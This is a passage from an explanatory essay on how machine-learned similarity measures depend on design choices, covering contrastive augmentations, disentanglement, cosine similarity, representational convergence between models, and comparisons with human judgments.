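| 1/2 | 62.6 | 76.5 |
| 1 | 63.2 | 75.7 |
| 1, plus blurring | 64.5 | 75.4 |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the distortion removes a shortcut. Two crops of one photograph tend to contain the same colours, so without the distortion a network can match them by colour and learn little about the objects. The reason for the distortion is therefore partly technical, since it makes the matching task harder even though ignoring colour does not help a network that learns from labels.

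The temperature τ also affected accuracy, which was 64.4% at τ = 0.1 and 58.0% at τ = 1. Preferring the first setting doesn't require a moral reason or a particular interest in colour.

Training also discards information about the alterations. When the researchers added rotation to the alterations, another network predicted from h which of four rotations an image had with 67.6% accuracy. From z, its accuracy was only 25.6%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. This may explain why h gave an accuracy more than ten percentage points higher than z on ImageNet. But users who compare images by h are using vectors to which the loss was never directly applied.

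SimCLR trains without labels, but its designers used ImageNet's labels to find out which alterations worked best. The labels therefore influenced the weighting through the designers' choice of alterations.

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the same alterations suit other tasks. They used MoCo, another contrastive method, on 100 of ImageNet's categories. Adding rotation to the alterations lowered its accuracy at identifying an image's orientation from 61.1% to 43.3%, and its accuracy at identifying objects from 81.0% to 79.4%. They then built a network with several embeddings, one insensitive to every alteration and others each sensitive to one. Also with rotation included, this network scored 65.2% on orientation and 80.2% on objects.

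They used a larger version of this network to test which information each task needed. They started with the embedding that ignored colour, rotation and texture, then added the other embeddings to it. The table again gives accuracy in per cent.

| Embeddings used | 100 kinds of object | 1,010 species | Objects in corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all three | 78.5 | 38.5 | 48.0 |
| Plus colour-sensitive | 79.7 | 42.9 | 47.1 |
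| Plus rotation-sensitive | 81.5 | 41.4 | 52.6 |
| Plus texture-sensitive | 80.3 | 43.0 | 44.1 |
| All four | 82.2 | 45.9 | 48.0 |

Colour information helped much more with naming species than with naming objects. Some of the improvement may come from giving the classifier more numbers, but that would not explain why texture information made it worse at recognizing corrupted images.

Whether a program should ignore colour in a picture depends on its task. Ignoring colour helps a program count birds in both shade and sunshine, but may prevent it from telling two species apart. A program that maps a city's traffic lights should find them whichever lamp is lit, while a program that drives a car has to tell red from green. If the designer of the driving program trained it with colour distortion that turned red into green, the loss would favour giving "stop" and "go" similar vectors. This would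 be dangerous, but people with opposed politics would agree that it was a mistake, so it is a case of purpose-dependence.

A change that improves a representation for one use can make it worse for another, even on the same images. *A Contrastive Learning Approach to Auroral Identification and Classification* (2021) reports that colour distortion made classification of aurora images somewhat more accurate but made the embeddings worse for clustering.

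### Training with almost no alterations

More recent experiments weaken the claim that designers have to specify what to ignore. In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) studied DINOv2, which trains a network to match the output of a slowly changing copy of itself when the two are given different views of the same photograph. They compared four ways of making the views and measured accuracy on ImageNet after training on 142 million images.

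| How the views differ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and separate colour changes, blurring and flips | 84.4% |
| Cropping and resizing, with the same other changes to every view | 84.0% |
| Cropping and resizing only | 83.5% |
| Cropping only | 83.4% |

The second row separates two possible benefits of altering images. Applying the same colour change to every view of an image still makes the training images more varied, but does less to train the network to ignore colour. Compared with the first row, this lowered the score by 1.3 points with about a million training images and by 0.4 points with 142 million. Moutakanni and colleagues conclude that alterations help mainly by enlarging the dataset, and only secondarily by training the network to ignore certain features.

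They also explain why earlier researchers thought otherwise. SimCLR had lost 27.6 points on ImageNet with only cropping and resizing, but those experiments used much less data. DINOv2 also lost 29.1 points on the small dataset when the team kept training settings meant for large datasets.

This is good evidence that a network can learn useful similarities without anyone listing colour or blur as irrelevant. But cropping still involves a judgment, because it treats two parts of one photograph as belonging together. If one crop shows a bird and another shows the branch it sits on, training moves their vectors closer together because the photographer put both in the frame.

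Models with similar ImageNet scores can also perform differently on other datasets. In tests of models trained on a medium-sized dataset, replacing the full set of alterations with cropping alone raised accuracy on traffic signs from 80.3% to 85.1%, but lowered it on company logos from 80.1% to 76.9%. Removing the colour changes does not by itself explain the gain on signs, because accuracy fell to 76.3% when the researchers removed them but still varied the size of the crops. The full set also did slightly worse than simpler ones on most of the medical and satellite images. The researchers point out that designers had tuned most such methods on ImageNet.

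Other methods replace this choice with a different one. *Unsupervised Transformer Pre-Training for Images* (2025) calls the reliance on hand-made alterations an important limitation of the DINO approach, and describes an alternative, I-JEPA, which hides parts of an image and learns to predict a representation of them. Another option is equivariance, where altering an image changes its vector in a predictable way. *Soft Task-Aware Routing of Experts for Equivariant Representation Learning* (2025) combines a loss that rewards equivariance with one that rewards ignoring the alteration. Someone has to choose the coefficient that balances the two losses.

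A network trained on altered images can still retain information about the alterations. *SEIS* (2026) compared image classifiers trained with and without geometric alterations such as rotation. In the deeper layers, the equivariance score was about 0.62 for classifiers trained with the alterations and 0.45 for those trained without them. The information a network retains depends on the loss as well as on the altered examples.

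A network's architecture can also determine how colour affects its representations. In *A Hypertoroidal Covering for Perfect Color Equivariance*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) built the geometry of hue, saturation and brightness into a network, so that changes in colour change its representations predictably. It predicted better than conventional networks on tasks such as distinguishing closely related categories and analysing medical images.

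### More than one set of factors

Some researchers hoped that a network could discover the basic respects in which things differ. If it described every picture with separate numbers for size, position and colour, users could weight these however they liked. Such a representation is called "disentangled" because changing one underlying factor changes only one number.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this is impossible from unlabelled data without an inductive bias. Suppose that d independent factors, with d greater than 1, generate the data:

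$$p(z)=\prod_{i=1}^{d}p(z_i)$$

According to the theorem, infinitely many reversible functions f give f(z) the same distribution as z while making every component of f(z) depend on every component of z. In symbols, ∂f_i/∂u_j is nonzero almost everywhere for all i and j.

For example, let a and b be the size and brightness of a shape. Suppose that they vary independently, both following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Define two new numbers:

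$$u=\frac{a+b}{\sqrt2},\qquad v=\frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

The variables u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve. Anyone who knows u and v can work out a and b, so either pair is enough to generate the pictures. A program given only the pictures therefore cannot determine which pair is the "real" one. The same difficulty arose for ducks with "white" and "first if and only if white".

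This particular change does not alter Euclidean distances when both numbers count equally. But giving u and v different weights cannot make size count for more than brightness, because u and v each mix the two.

The theorem doesn't restrict how factors generate the data. Locatello's team accepts that real data may have structure that a suitable inductive bias could exploit, so they also tested existing methods. They trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods, six strengths of regularization (a penalty added to the loss, here to encourage separate factors), 50 random starting points and seven datasets. They knew the true factors, such as shape and position, and scored each model in six ways on how well it separated them.

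On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in these scores. Method and regularization strength together explained 59%, and the random starting point accounted for the rest. The team found no reliable way to identify good models without labels. Judged by the same score, the settings that worked best on one dataset matched or beat randomly chosen settings on another dataset only 59.3% of the time.

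*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, also reports that the scoring methods can differ in what they count as disentangled. Most of the datasets showed simple artificial images, so the exact percentages may not apply to ordinary photographs.

The experiment is a counterexample to the claim that values must settle whatever the data leave open. Much of the difference between these models came from random numbers, which reflect nobody's purpose or moral view.

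### What cosine similarity measures after training

After training, users still have to choose a measure to compare the vectors. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* that cosine similarity, the usual choice, can give arbitrary results.

They studied simple recommendation systems. Let X be a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, recording who watched what. The system learns two tables, A and B, each with a row for every film and k columns. It predicts viewing with XABᵀ, where the superscript T swaps rows and columns. The rows of XA are the users' embeddings, and the rows of B are the films'. One common way to train the system is to solve

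$$\min_{A,B}\ \lVert X-XAB^{T}\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert AB^{T}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the prediction error, and the second is a regularization penalty with strength λ. Both depend only on the product ABᵀ.

Now take any table D with nonzero numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Replace A with AD, and B with BD⁻¹. The product stays the same:

$$(AD)(BD^{-1})^{T}=ADD^{-1}B^{T}=AB^{T}$$

The predictions and the loss are therefore unchanged, but the films' vectors have been stretched in some dimensions and squeezed in others, which changes the angles between them.

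For example, two films with the vectors (1,1) and (1,−1) have a cosine similarity of 0. Tripling the first number in each vector gives (3,1) and (3,−1), with a similarity of 0.8, while tripling the second instead gives a similarity of −0.8. Neither change affects the program's recommendations if it also divides the matching number in every user's vector by three. As with metres and centimetres, the similarity depends on the units, but here nobody chose them.

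When k equals the number of films, one choice of D makes the cosine similarity between any two different films zero. All pairs of different films are then equally similar, as in the ugly duckling theorem, although the recommendations are as good as before.

Steck and colleagues also examined a second penalty, λ(‖XA‖² + ‖B‖²), which applies to the users' and films' vectors separately. Stretching a dimension in one set of vectors and shrinking it in the other changes this penalty, so the solution is unique apart from rotations, which do not affect cosine similarity. The choice of penalty therefore determines whether the similarities are unique. The researchers do not settle whether the unique similarities are the most useful ones, and they cite earlier experiments in which the first penalty gave more accurate predictions on new data.

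To illustrate the effect, the researchers simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five groups. With the first penalty, three moderate choices of D produced very different patterns of similarity. The proofs cover only linear models, though the researchers expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems.

In the clothes shop example, cross-validation showed whether metres or centimetres worked better, because the two weightings gave different predictions. It can't show which value of D is better here, because every value gives the same recommendations. A film company that wants to show customers "similar films" would need other evidence, such as which films customers say are similar.

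Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem is how the vectors are trained. He argues that if training forces every vector to have a length of 1, the arbitrariness disappears, because stretching would usually break that rule. Many current models are trained this way, including SimCLR and CLIP, which learns to match images with captions.

His proof has a gap, however. Even after the two films' vectors are shortened to length 1, a suitable stretch can keep both at that length while changing their similarity from 0 to 0.8. A third film at (1,0) would rule out that stretch, and a large collection of varied films will usually rule out every such stretch. The reply therefore holds in most practical cases, but not all.

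Even a unique set of similarities depends on the choice of measure. Bouhsine writes that choosing a distance function is "not a neutral algorithmic decision", because it commits the user to a view of which differences matter. *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) makes the more general point that any reversible linear change preserves the information in a set of embeddings but can alter their cosine similarities.

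Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022), in *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, found that cosine similarity between embeddings from BERT, an older language model, understated how similar frequent words were compared with people's judgments. They traced the effect to how often the words appeared in BERT's training data.

More recent models still score similarity on different scales. According to *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (2026), a cosine of 0.8 corresponds to a human similarity rating of 0.763 with one model and 0.189 with another, for the same sentence pairs. A company that merges documents above a fixed score could therefore merge very different pairs after changing models. The paper corrects the scale by matching scores to human ratings, but this keeps the order of the pairs, so it cannot fix pairs that are ranked wrongly.

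*Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) tested whether models put expressions for similar physical measurements close together. Cosine similarity gives every dimension the same prior weight, so the researchers trained a simple formula to reweight the dimensions. For one model, e5_large_v2, rank agreement with the correct answers rose from 35.7 to 48.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but the average over all models rose only from 33.4 to 36.4. Some embeddings evidently contained useful information about quantities that cosine similarity did not capture.

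### Similarity for a stated task

Some text-embedding models now let users state a purpose by adding an instruction to the text. The same text gets a different vector with each instruction. In an example from *Beyond instruction-conditioning, MoTE* (2025), the instruction is to represent an Amazon comment so that it can be classified as positive or negative.

A model told to sort reviews by opinion should place a review praising a kettle close to one praising a novel, but if told to sort by product, it should place the same review close to a complaint about a kettle. *Don't Reinvent the Wheel* (2025) describes this as reorganizing the similarities so that the same texts form different clusters. *Lend Me Your Eyes* (2026) starts from the same idea, that there are several valid ways to group or compare a text. Purpose-dependence is a design requirement for such models.

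The instructions do not always have much effect. Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026), in *Your Prompt Should Do More*, tested eight current models with about 50 instructions, some irrelevant and one made of random letters. The models had to match science questions with their answers and English sentences with their translations. Relevant instructions tended to score higher, but irrelevant ones often did as well. If N is the total number of relevant instructions for the science questions, only 14% to 57% of the N best-scoring instructions were relevant, depending on the model. For one of the strongest models, the random letters were among the best-scoring instructions.

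Most tests of these models cannot detect the problem, because the documents rarely include texts that are close in meaning to the query but unsuitable for the task. If someone asks which gas plants absorb and wants an answer, "carbon dioxide" should rank above "What gas do plants take in?", which is closer in meaning but doesn't answer the question. When Myntti and colleagues added rephrased questions like this to the documents, models could fail to follow even simple instructions.

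They suspect the cause is contrastive training that takes its negative examples only from documents, not from rephrased queries. Further training with rephrased queries as negatives improved the models substantially and had little effect on other tasks. A user can therefore state a purpose and still not get a similarity measure that matches it. The instruction's effect depends on which texts the developers treated as dissimilar during training.

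### Which choices could need a moral reason

These experiments mostly score embeddings on tasks such as naming species or finding answers. They are good evidence that the right similarity measure depends on the task, but they do not test whether anyone needs a moral reason to prefer one embedding to another. That depends on how people use the embedding, so the same choice can be technical in one application and moral in another.

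| Choice | Usual reason for it | When it could need a moral reason |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, regularization, length of vectors | Technical: accurate and stable training | Two settings are equally accurate but make mistakes about different people |
| Architecture | Technical, or purpose: keeping colour for medical images | The more accurate design is harder for patients to question |
| Alterations and instructions | Purpose: which differences matter for the task | Counting a difference between people would be unfair |
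| Data, captions and labels | Availability and purpose | The developer has to decide whose photographs to use, or how to describe the people in them |
| Final measure | Habit, or agreement with human ratings | The raters disagree about which people are alike |

People's choices affect similarity less obviously when they write captions used to train image-text models than when they label a medical dataset. A model may place two wedding photographs close together because both captions mention weddings, or far apart because one mentions the couple's religion. The caption writers did not need to think about similarity, but their habits of description influence it and can introduce social bias into the embedding.

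Suppose a firm trains an embedding of recorded job interviews to compare applicants with its successful employees. The designer raises or lowers the pitch of each recording and treats the two versions as a positive pair. If she does this because microphones distort pitch, her reason is technical. But if a model that counts pitch predicts managers' past decisions better, and she rejects it because she thinks an applicant's voice should not affect the outcome, her weighting rests on a moral judgment. She has tried to make the distance between the two versions nearly zero, so that under individual fairness a program relying on that distance would have to treat them almost identically.

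Even if the embedding ignored pitch, it could still reflect sex in other ways, such as through job history. The training code could be the same whatever her reason for the choice, so nobody could tell from the code alone whether she made it for moral reasons.

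## Comparisons of learned representations with each other and with people

Networks that different teams built for different jobs often learn similarity measures that agree to some extent. These measures ought to disagree if nearness in an embedding came only from the designers' choices. Some researchers think they agree because all the networks are learning the structure of the same world. In that case, the weighting in a learned similarity measure would come partly from the world, as Quine expected of similarity in a mature science.

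### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks with different goals and different kinds of data are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. Photographs and sentences correspond to the shadows, and the hypothesis is that networks trained on either will end up with the same model of the reality that produced them.

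Nobody can compare two embeddings number by number, because they may have different numbers of components and the components have no shared meaning. Researchers therefore compare which things each model treats as similar. They call the degree of agreement representational alignment. To measure it, Huh and colleagues take n items, list the k nearest neighbours of each item under models f and g, and work out how much the two lists overlap on average:

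$$m(f,g)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_f(i)\cap S_g(i)|}{k}$$

S_f(i) is the list for item i under model f. The score is 1 if all the lists match and 0 if none of them overlap. Suppose two models each place six pictures along a line:

| Picture | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Poodle | 0 | 0 |
| Beagle | 1 | 1 |
| Tabby cat | 10 | 30 |
| Siamese cat | 11 | 31 |
| Lorry | 30 | 10 |
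| Van | 31 | 11 |

With k = 1 the score is 1, because both models pair dog with dog, cat with cat and vehicle with vehicle. With k = 3 it falls to 0.33. The poodle's neighbours are the beagle and the two cats in the first model, but the beagle and the two vehicles in the second, and each of the other pictures also has only one of its three neighbours in common between the models. With k = 5 every list contains all the other pictures, so the score is 1 again. The first model places dogs closer to cats and the second places them closer to vehicles, but the score reflects this difference only at some values of k.

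Huh and colleagues used k = 10. They first compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs of places and also tested them on 19 classification tasks. Models that did well on more of the tasks agreed more with each other, while the weak models differed in many ways.

They then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The vision model embedded only the images and the language model only the captions. A high score means that images the vision model places close together tend to have captions the language model places close together. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its similarities matched those of the vision models. This is surprising because the language models were trained without pictures, and it is hard to explain if each model's similarities came only from its own designers.

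However, the highest score was only about 0.16, while unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues leave open whether 0.16 means strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with a lot left to explain.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" explains convergence partly by arguing that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve a few. A network that has to recognize species, read signs and judge distances cannot ignore colour, shape or size. On this explanation, a system built for one purpose might not converge. The paper accepts this and gives the example of a program that predicts protein structure. So a general-purpose weighting, like the normalized information distance, may not suit someone with one narrow purpose, even if every model converges on it.

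### A proof for an ideal world

Huh and colleagues also describe conditions under which convergence is certain. Imagine a world made of separate events, and a contrastive learner whose positive pairs are observations that occur close together in time. With enough data and capacity, the learner's similarity score for two observations a and b becomes, apart from a constant,

$$K(a,b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

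This quantity is called pointwise mutual information, where P(a, b) is the probability of observing a and b together. If a saucepan and steam each appear 10% of the time and are unrelated, they should appear together 1% of the time. If they appear together 4% of the time, the score is log 4, or about 1.4. When every event has exactly one image and one sentence, the images and sentences have the same probabilities, so a vision learner and a language learner arrive at the same scores.

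The researchers tested this on colours. They recorded which colours occur near each other in small photographs and compared the result with the distances between colour words in language models. Both gave roughly the same arrangement of colours that people perceive.

The proof still leaves choices in the similarity measure, because somebody has to decide how close together two events must be to form a pair. Landing at an airport and unpacking a suitcase rarely happen within a minute of each other but often happen within a day, so a learner with a one-day window would treat them as more alike than a learner with a one-minute window would. Real images and sentences also don't match one to one. The researchers point out that no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech".

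*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on different kinds of data reach the same representation, up to a rotation, if the data depict one world and the positive pairs relate the same states of it. Rotations don't change Euclidean distances or cosine similarities, so such models would agree on every comparison. In the paper's experiments, a text encoder with 109 million parameters agreed with vision models more closely than language models 660 times its size did. Ordinary language models learn by predicting the next word, which apparently produces this agreement only slowly. The result supports the idea that a common structure exists, but two teams are sure to find the same one only if they pair things in the same way.

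### Translating between embeddings

If two embeddings have the same shape, it should be possible to translate one into the other without any matched pairs of vectors. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present vec2vec, a program that does this for text. It receives a million vectors from each of two models, computed from different passages so that no sentence is represented in both sets.

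The program trains networks that convert vectors from each model into a common form and back out into either model's space. Its loss rewards three main things:

- A second network should be unable to tell translated vectors from real ones.
- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
- Vectors that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

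To test a translation, the researchers checked whether it was closer to the correct vector than to any of the other 8,191 in a batch. Across 20 combinations of five text models, translations passed this test 82% to 100% of the time. Without the third part of the loss, the success rate for one pair of models fell from 91% to zero, so the translations evidently depended on the relations between vectors.

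Vec2vec is some of the strongest evidence that learned similarity is more than one designer's choice. If each designer had weighted properties independently, the two models' vectors would have been arranged differently, and there would have been no way to match them using unpaired data.

This is weaker evidence that the similarity comes from the world. Three of the five models are built on BERT, and between these three the correct vector was the nearest at least 99% of the time without any translation. Results were also much worse on texts less like the training texts, which came from questions and Wikipedia answers. On medical records, translation between models with different foundations succeeded 1% to 60% of the time. Translation into the space of the image-caption model CLIP succeeded 0% to 35% of the time. Jha and colleagues also limit their conjecture to networks with the same objective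 and the same kind of data, which are two of the choices that could explain the agreement.

### Re-tests with shuffled captions and larger collections

Some of the original evidence for the Platonic Representation Hypothesis was an artifact of how researchers calculated agreement between models. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways larger models can get higher agreement scores without being more alike.

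Width and depth can both make two networks appear more similar than they are. Wide networks produce vectors with many components, and when there are few examples, unrelated vectors of this kind can appear related by chance. Depth matters because each layer produces its own representation, and researchers usually report the best match between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs of layers, while two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the deeper networks have more chances to produce a close match by coincidence.

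To correct for both, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their images, and found the score τ that mismatched data exceeded only 5% of the time. If s is the original score, the corrected one is

$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

If s is 0.30 and τ is 0.20, for example, the corrected score is 0.125.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Before the correction, centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares the similarities between all the items, had a correlation of 0.86 with the language model's ability. Afterwards, the correlation was 0.45. The correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are neighbours, but they find little evidence that models converge on distances or on the overall layout. They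 call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply in *From Plato to Aristotle* that correcting a maximum over layers can cause the fall in CKA, so whether the overall layout converges is still open.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also question the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 images, a car may be the nearest neighbour of another car because there are so few cars. With millions of images, the two kinds of model can find different but reasonable neighbours. A vision model can find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

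| Comparison, k = 10 | 1,024 items | 15 million items |
|---|---|---|
| Vision model with language model | 0.135 | 0.008 |

Models of the same kind still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so having more items does not by itself eliminate agreement. The score between vision and language models also stayed stable when k was kept at 1% of the items as the collection grew. So the models agree about broad categories, such as cars, but mostly disagree about which cars are most alike. This also explains why agreement about neighbours remained after the correction by Gröger and colleagues, who tested lists of 10 neighbours among 1,024 items, or about 1%.

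The second claim, that better language models agree more with vision models, also looked weaker when Koepke and colleagues repeated the original test with 55 language models. The newer models did not continue the trend on four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, though they partly did on two older measures of language ability. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) reports that the trend continues for newer models if the captions are clean and informative. But it too finds that vision and language models agree far less with each other than models of the same kind do. Better captions probably account for part of the gap. In Koepke and colleagues' experiments, longer descriptions helped up to about 100 to 250 words and then made little difference.

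### Choosing a score of agreement

A score of agreement is itself a similarity measure, so it has its own weighting, as the indices for comparing groupings do. Koepke and colleagues compared vision and language models on the same photographs and expressed the agreement as a percentage of the agreement between two vision models. The result was 83% to 92% with CKA, but 51% to 58% with representational similarity analysis, which ranks all pairs of items by similarity and correlates the two rankings. CKA depends mostly on a few broad differences between items, while representational similarity analysis gives more weight to small differences.

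*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that such scores differ in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover near or distant items. Some compare only which items are neighbours, while others also compare how close those items are.

Huh and colleagues report that they tried CKA first and found a very weak trend, even between models of the same kind. They then chose nearest neighbours, partly because it may not matter exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. That reason is sensible and has no moral content, but it is a judgment about which similarities matter, and they made it after seeing that CKA gave a weaker result.

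*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues on philosophical grounds that anyone who accepts the hypothesis risks mistaking accidental correlations for genuine representation of the world. It recommends analysing representations by the tasks they serve. This would give the hypothesis more content, but it would also make the theory depend on purposes, and part of the theory's appeal was that it didn't need them.

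### Other reasons why models agree

Even real agreement may have a cause other than the structure of the world. Most large models have similar architectures, are trained on one of a few objectives, and learn from overlapping collections of internet text and of photographs that people took and captioned. Huh and colleagues themselves mention that developers often want systems that reason like people, which could push models towards human-like representations even if other kinds are possible.

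One way to test for the influence of architecture is to compare untrained networks. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found an average CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so training made the models less alike by this measure. These figures should be read with some caution because Gröger and colleagues found that width inflates CKA. But they show that a high score does not prove that two models have learned the same thing.

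The training objective also affects how similar models' representations are. In the original study, CLIP's representations were more similar to those of language models than other vision models' were, presumably because CLIP had learned from captions. They became less similar after CLIP was trained further to name ImageNet's categories.

Shared data could also give every model the same prejudice. As with word distances computed from web pages, models that ten companies trained on the same texts could all place "woman" closer to "nurse" than to "surgeon" because the words are more closely associated in those texts. Their agreement would be good evidence about the texts, but it would not show that the weighting is free of social values. Huh and colleagues similarly expect larger models to exaggerate the biases in their data less and reflect them more accurately.

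### Natural latents

The researcher John Wentworth has proposed a more general reason for convergence, the natural abstraction hypothesis. On this view, the physical world contains summaries that a wide variety of minds would learn to use. For example, anyone who wants to predict what a gas will do far from where they measured it needs its temperature, but not the position of every molecule.

That is a conjecture about the world and about minds. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove something narrower. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different hidden variables, called latents. The observations have two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

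- **Mediation.** For someone who knows Λ, neither part provides any further information about the other. In symbols, P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- **Redundancy.** Each part is enough to work out Λ, so that Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

When a gas has settled to an even temperature, we can find that temperature from either of two well-separated portions, so the temperature is redundant. Once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the molecules in one portion from those in the other, so the temperature also mediates between the portions.

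The main theorem concerns what Alice can be sure of. Suppose Bob's latent also satisfies mediation, but she knows nothing else about it.

1. If Alice's latent is natural, Bob's latent determines it. Anything that X₁ and X₂ have in common has to pass through Bob's latent, because otherwise they would still be related once it was known. By redundancy, Alice's latent is something they have in common.
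2. If Alice's latent mediates but is not redundant, she has no such guarantee. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent, or X₂, since each satisfies mediation. Alice's latent is a function of both only if each part is enough to work it out.

Two natural latents for the same observations therefore contain the same information. Wentworth and Lorell also prove versions in which the conditions hold only approximately, which matters because exact natural latents are rare in practice.

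This comes closer than most proposals to a mathematical account of what Lewis called naturalness. The conditions don't refer to what Alice or Bob wants, and they can even distinguish "white" from "matched" ("first if and only if white") in the duck example. Suppose a duck's hatching order, colour and weight are independent. One report gives its hatching order and colour, and another gives its colour and whether it is heavy. Colour is then a natural latent, but "matched" is not, because nobody can work it out from the second report.

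But this depends on how the observations are divided. If the second report gave "matched" and weight, "matched" would be the natural latent and colour would not, even though the two reports together would contain the same information as before. Alice and Bob might well agree on the division if the parts are different places or times, but the theorem still has to assume that they do.

Natural latents also don't always exist. An exact one requires a quantity that each part determines with certainty and that accounts for everything the parts have in common. It is an empirical question whether the world contains enough approximate ones to cover ordinary categories such as trees or chairs. As evidence that it does, Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, which suggests that babies already have likely meanings in mind. They also cite Huh and colleagues'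 results, so the later re-tests weaken part of their evidence.

If the hypothesis is true, people and machines with different purposes could have many of the same categories available and could translate between them, but they might still weight those categories differently. For example, Bob's latent may include a duck's colour while his similarity measure gives colour a weight of zero.

### The odd one out

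Comparing models with people requires a large record of what people find similar. The best-known one uses THINGS, a collection of images of 1,854 everyday objects. Martin Hebart and colleagues showed online workers three objects at a time and asked which was the odd one out. In 2020 they published an analysis of about 1.5 million answers, and the set of answers later grew to 4.7 million.

The task doesn't ask people for a number, and the third object provides a context. Given a cat, a dog and a lion, people may pick the dog as the odd one out, but if the third object is a hammer, they keep the cat and dog together. The researchers define the similarity of two objects as the probability that people keep them together, averaged over the third objects. This evens out the context effects that Tversky and Medin found, but the average still depends on which objects are in the collection. Adding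 500 tools, for example, would change the measured similarity of a hammer and a saw.

Hebart's team then looked for a small set of dimensions that would predict the answers and found 49. People could easily name most of them, such as being related to animals, food or transport. The team derived the dimensions and their weights from the answers, without having to specify them beforehand. The answers came from workers in the United States who had been given no purpose beyond the question itself. People elsewhere would probably give many of the same answers about cats and hammers, but we can't tell from these data how many.

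Florian Mahner and colleagues used these judgments in 2025 to find out why an image classifier agrees with people. They had the network do the same task by keeping together the two images whose vectors were most similar, then derived dimensions from its answers in the same way. The people's dimensions mostly concerned what an object is or what it is for, while visual properties such as shape and texture played a much larger part in the network's. A network can therefore choose the same odd one out as a person for a different reason. It may group an orange with a lemon because both are round, while a person does so because both are fruit. Their answers would count as agreement, although the network would be more likely to add a tennis ball to the group.

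### Training models on human judgments

In a 2025 *Nature* paper, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues tried to make vision models organize things as people do, from broad categories such as animals down to fine distinctions within a category. Even 4.7 million judgments are few for training a large network, so they used a model to produce more.

1. They adjusted the embedding of an existing vision model, the teacher, until it predicted people's answers about the THINGS objects.
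2. The teacher then made odd-one-out choices for a much larger set of ordinary photographs.
3. They trained other vision models to reproduce the teacher's choices.

To test the result, the researchers collected new judgments from several hundred people, asking some questions about broad categories and others about fine distinctions. The retrained models matched people's answers better than the originals did and were uncertain about more of the questions that people found hard. They also improved at other tasks, including learning new categories from very few examples and recognizing objects in unusual photographs.

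These last improvements matter because they were on tasks other than matching human similarity judgments. If those judgments were arbitrary, copying them should not help a model with other tasks. Most likely, human categories contain useful information about the world, as Quine's account of natural selection would predict. But those tasks also relied on categories that people had named, so some of the improvement could come from matching one human standard with another.

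The human standard enters this method in the first step, and the teacher then applies it to photographs that none of the workers saw. Someone who later uses a retrained model cannot easily tell which similarities came from the photographs and which from the workers. This hardly matters for photographs of hammers and lemons, but if a company used the same method on photographs of job applicants, the implicit biases that Fleisher warns about would affect every applicant.

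### Similar texts with different grades

A similarity measure that generally agrees with people may still disagree with the people whose judgment matters. In *Testing the Validity of Embedding-Based Similarity and Clustering for Handwritten Physics Solutions*, Tauschhuber and Kortemeyer (2026) asked whether student answers with similar embeddings deserve similar marks. If they do, an examiner could mark one answer from each cluster and give the same mark to the others in that cluster.

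They used 992 handwritten solutions to four problems in an engineering thermodynamics exam at ETH Zurich. A language model transcribed each one in five ways, from a literal copy to an account in words of what the student had done, with instructions not to correct or judge anything. Nine embedding methods then turned every transcription into a vector. For each pair of solutions to the same problem, the researchers compared the similarity of the vectors with the similarity of the human marks, defined as

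$$-\,|s_i-s_j|$$

where s_i and s_j are the marks. They also clustered the vectors and checked whether solutions in the same cluster had similar marks.

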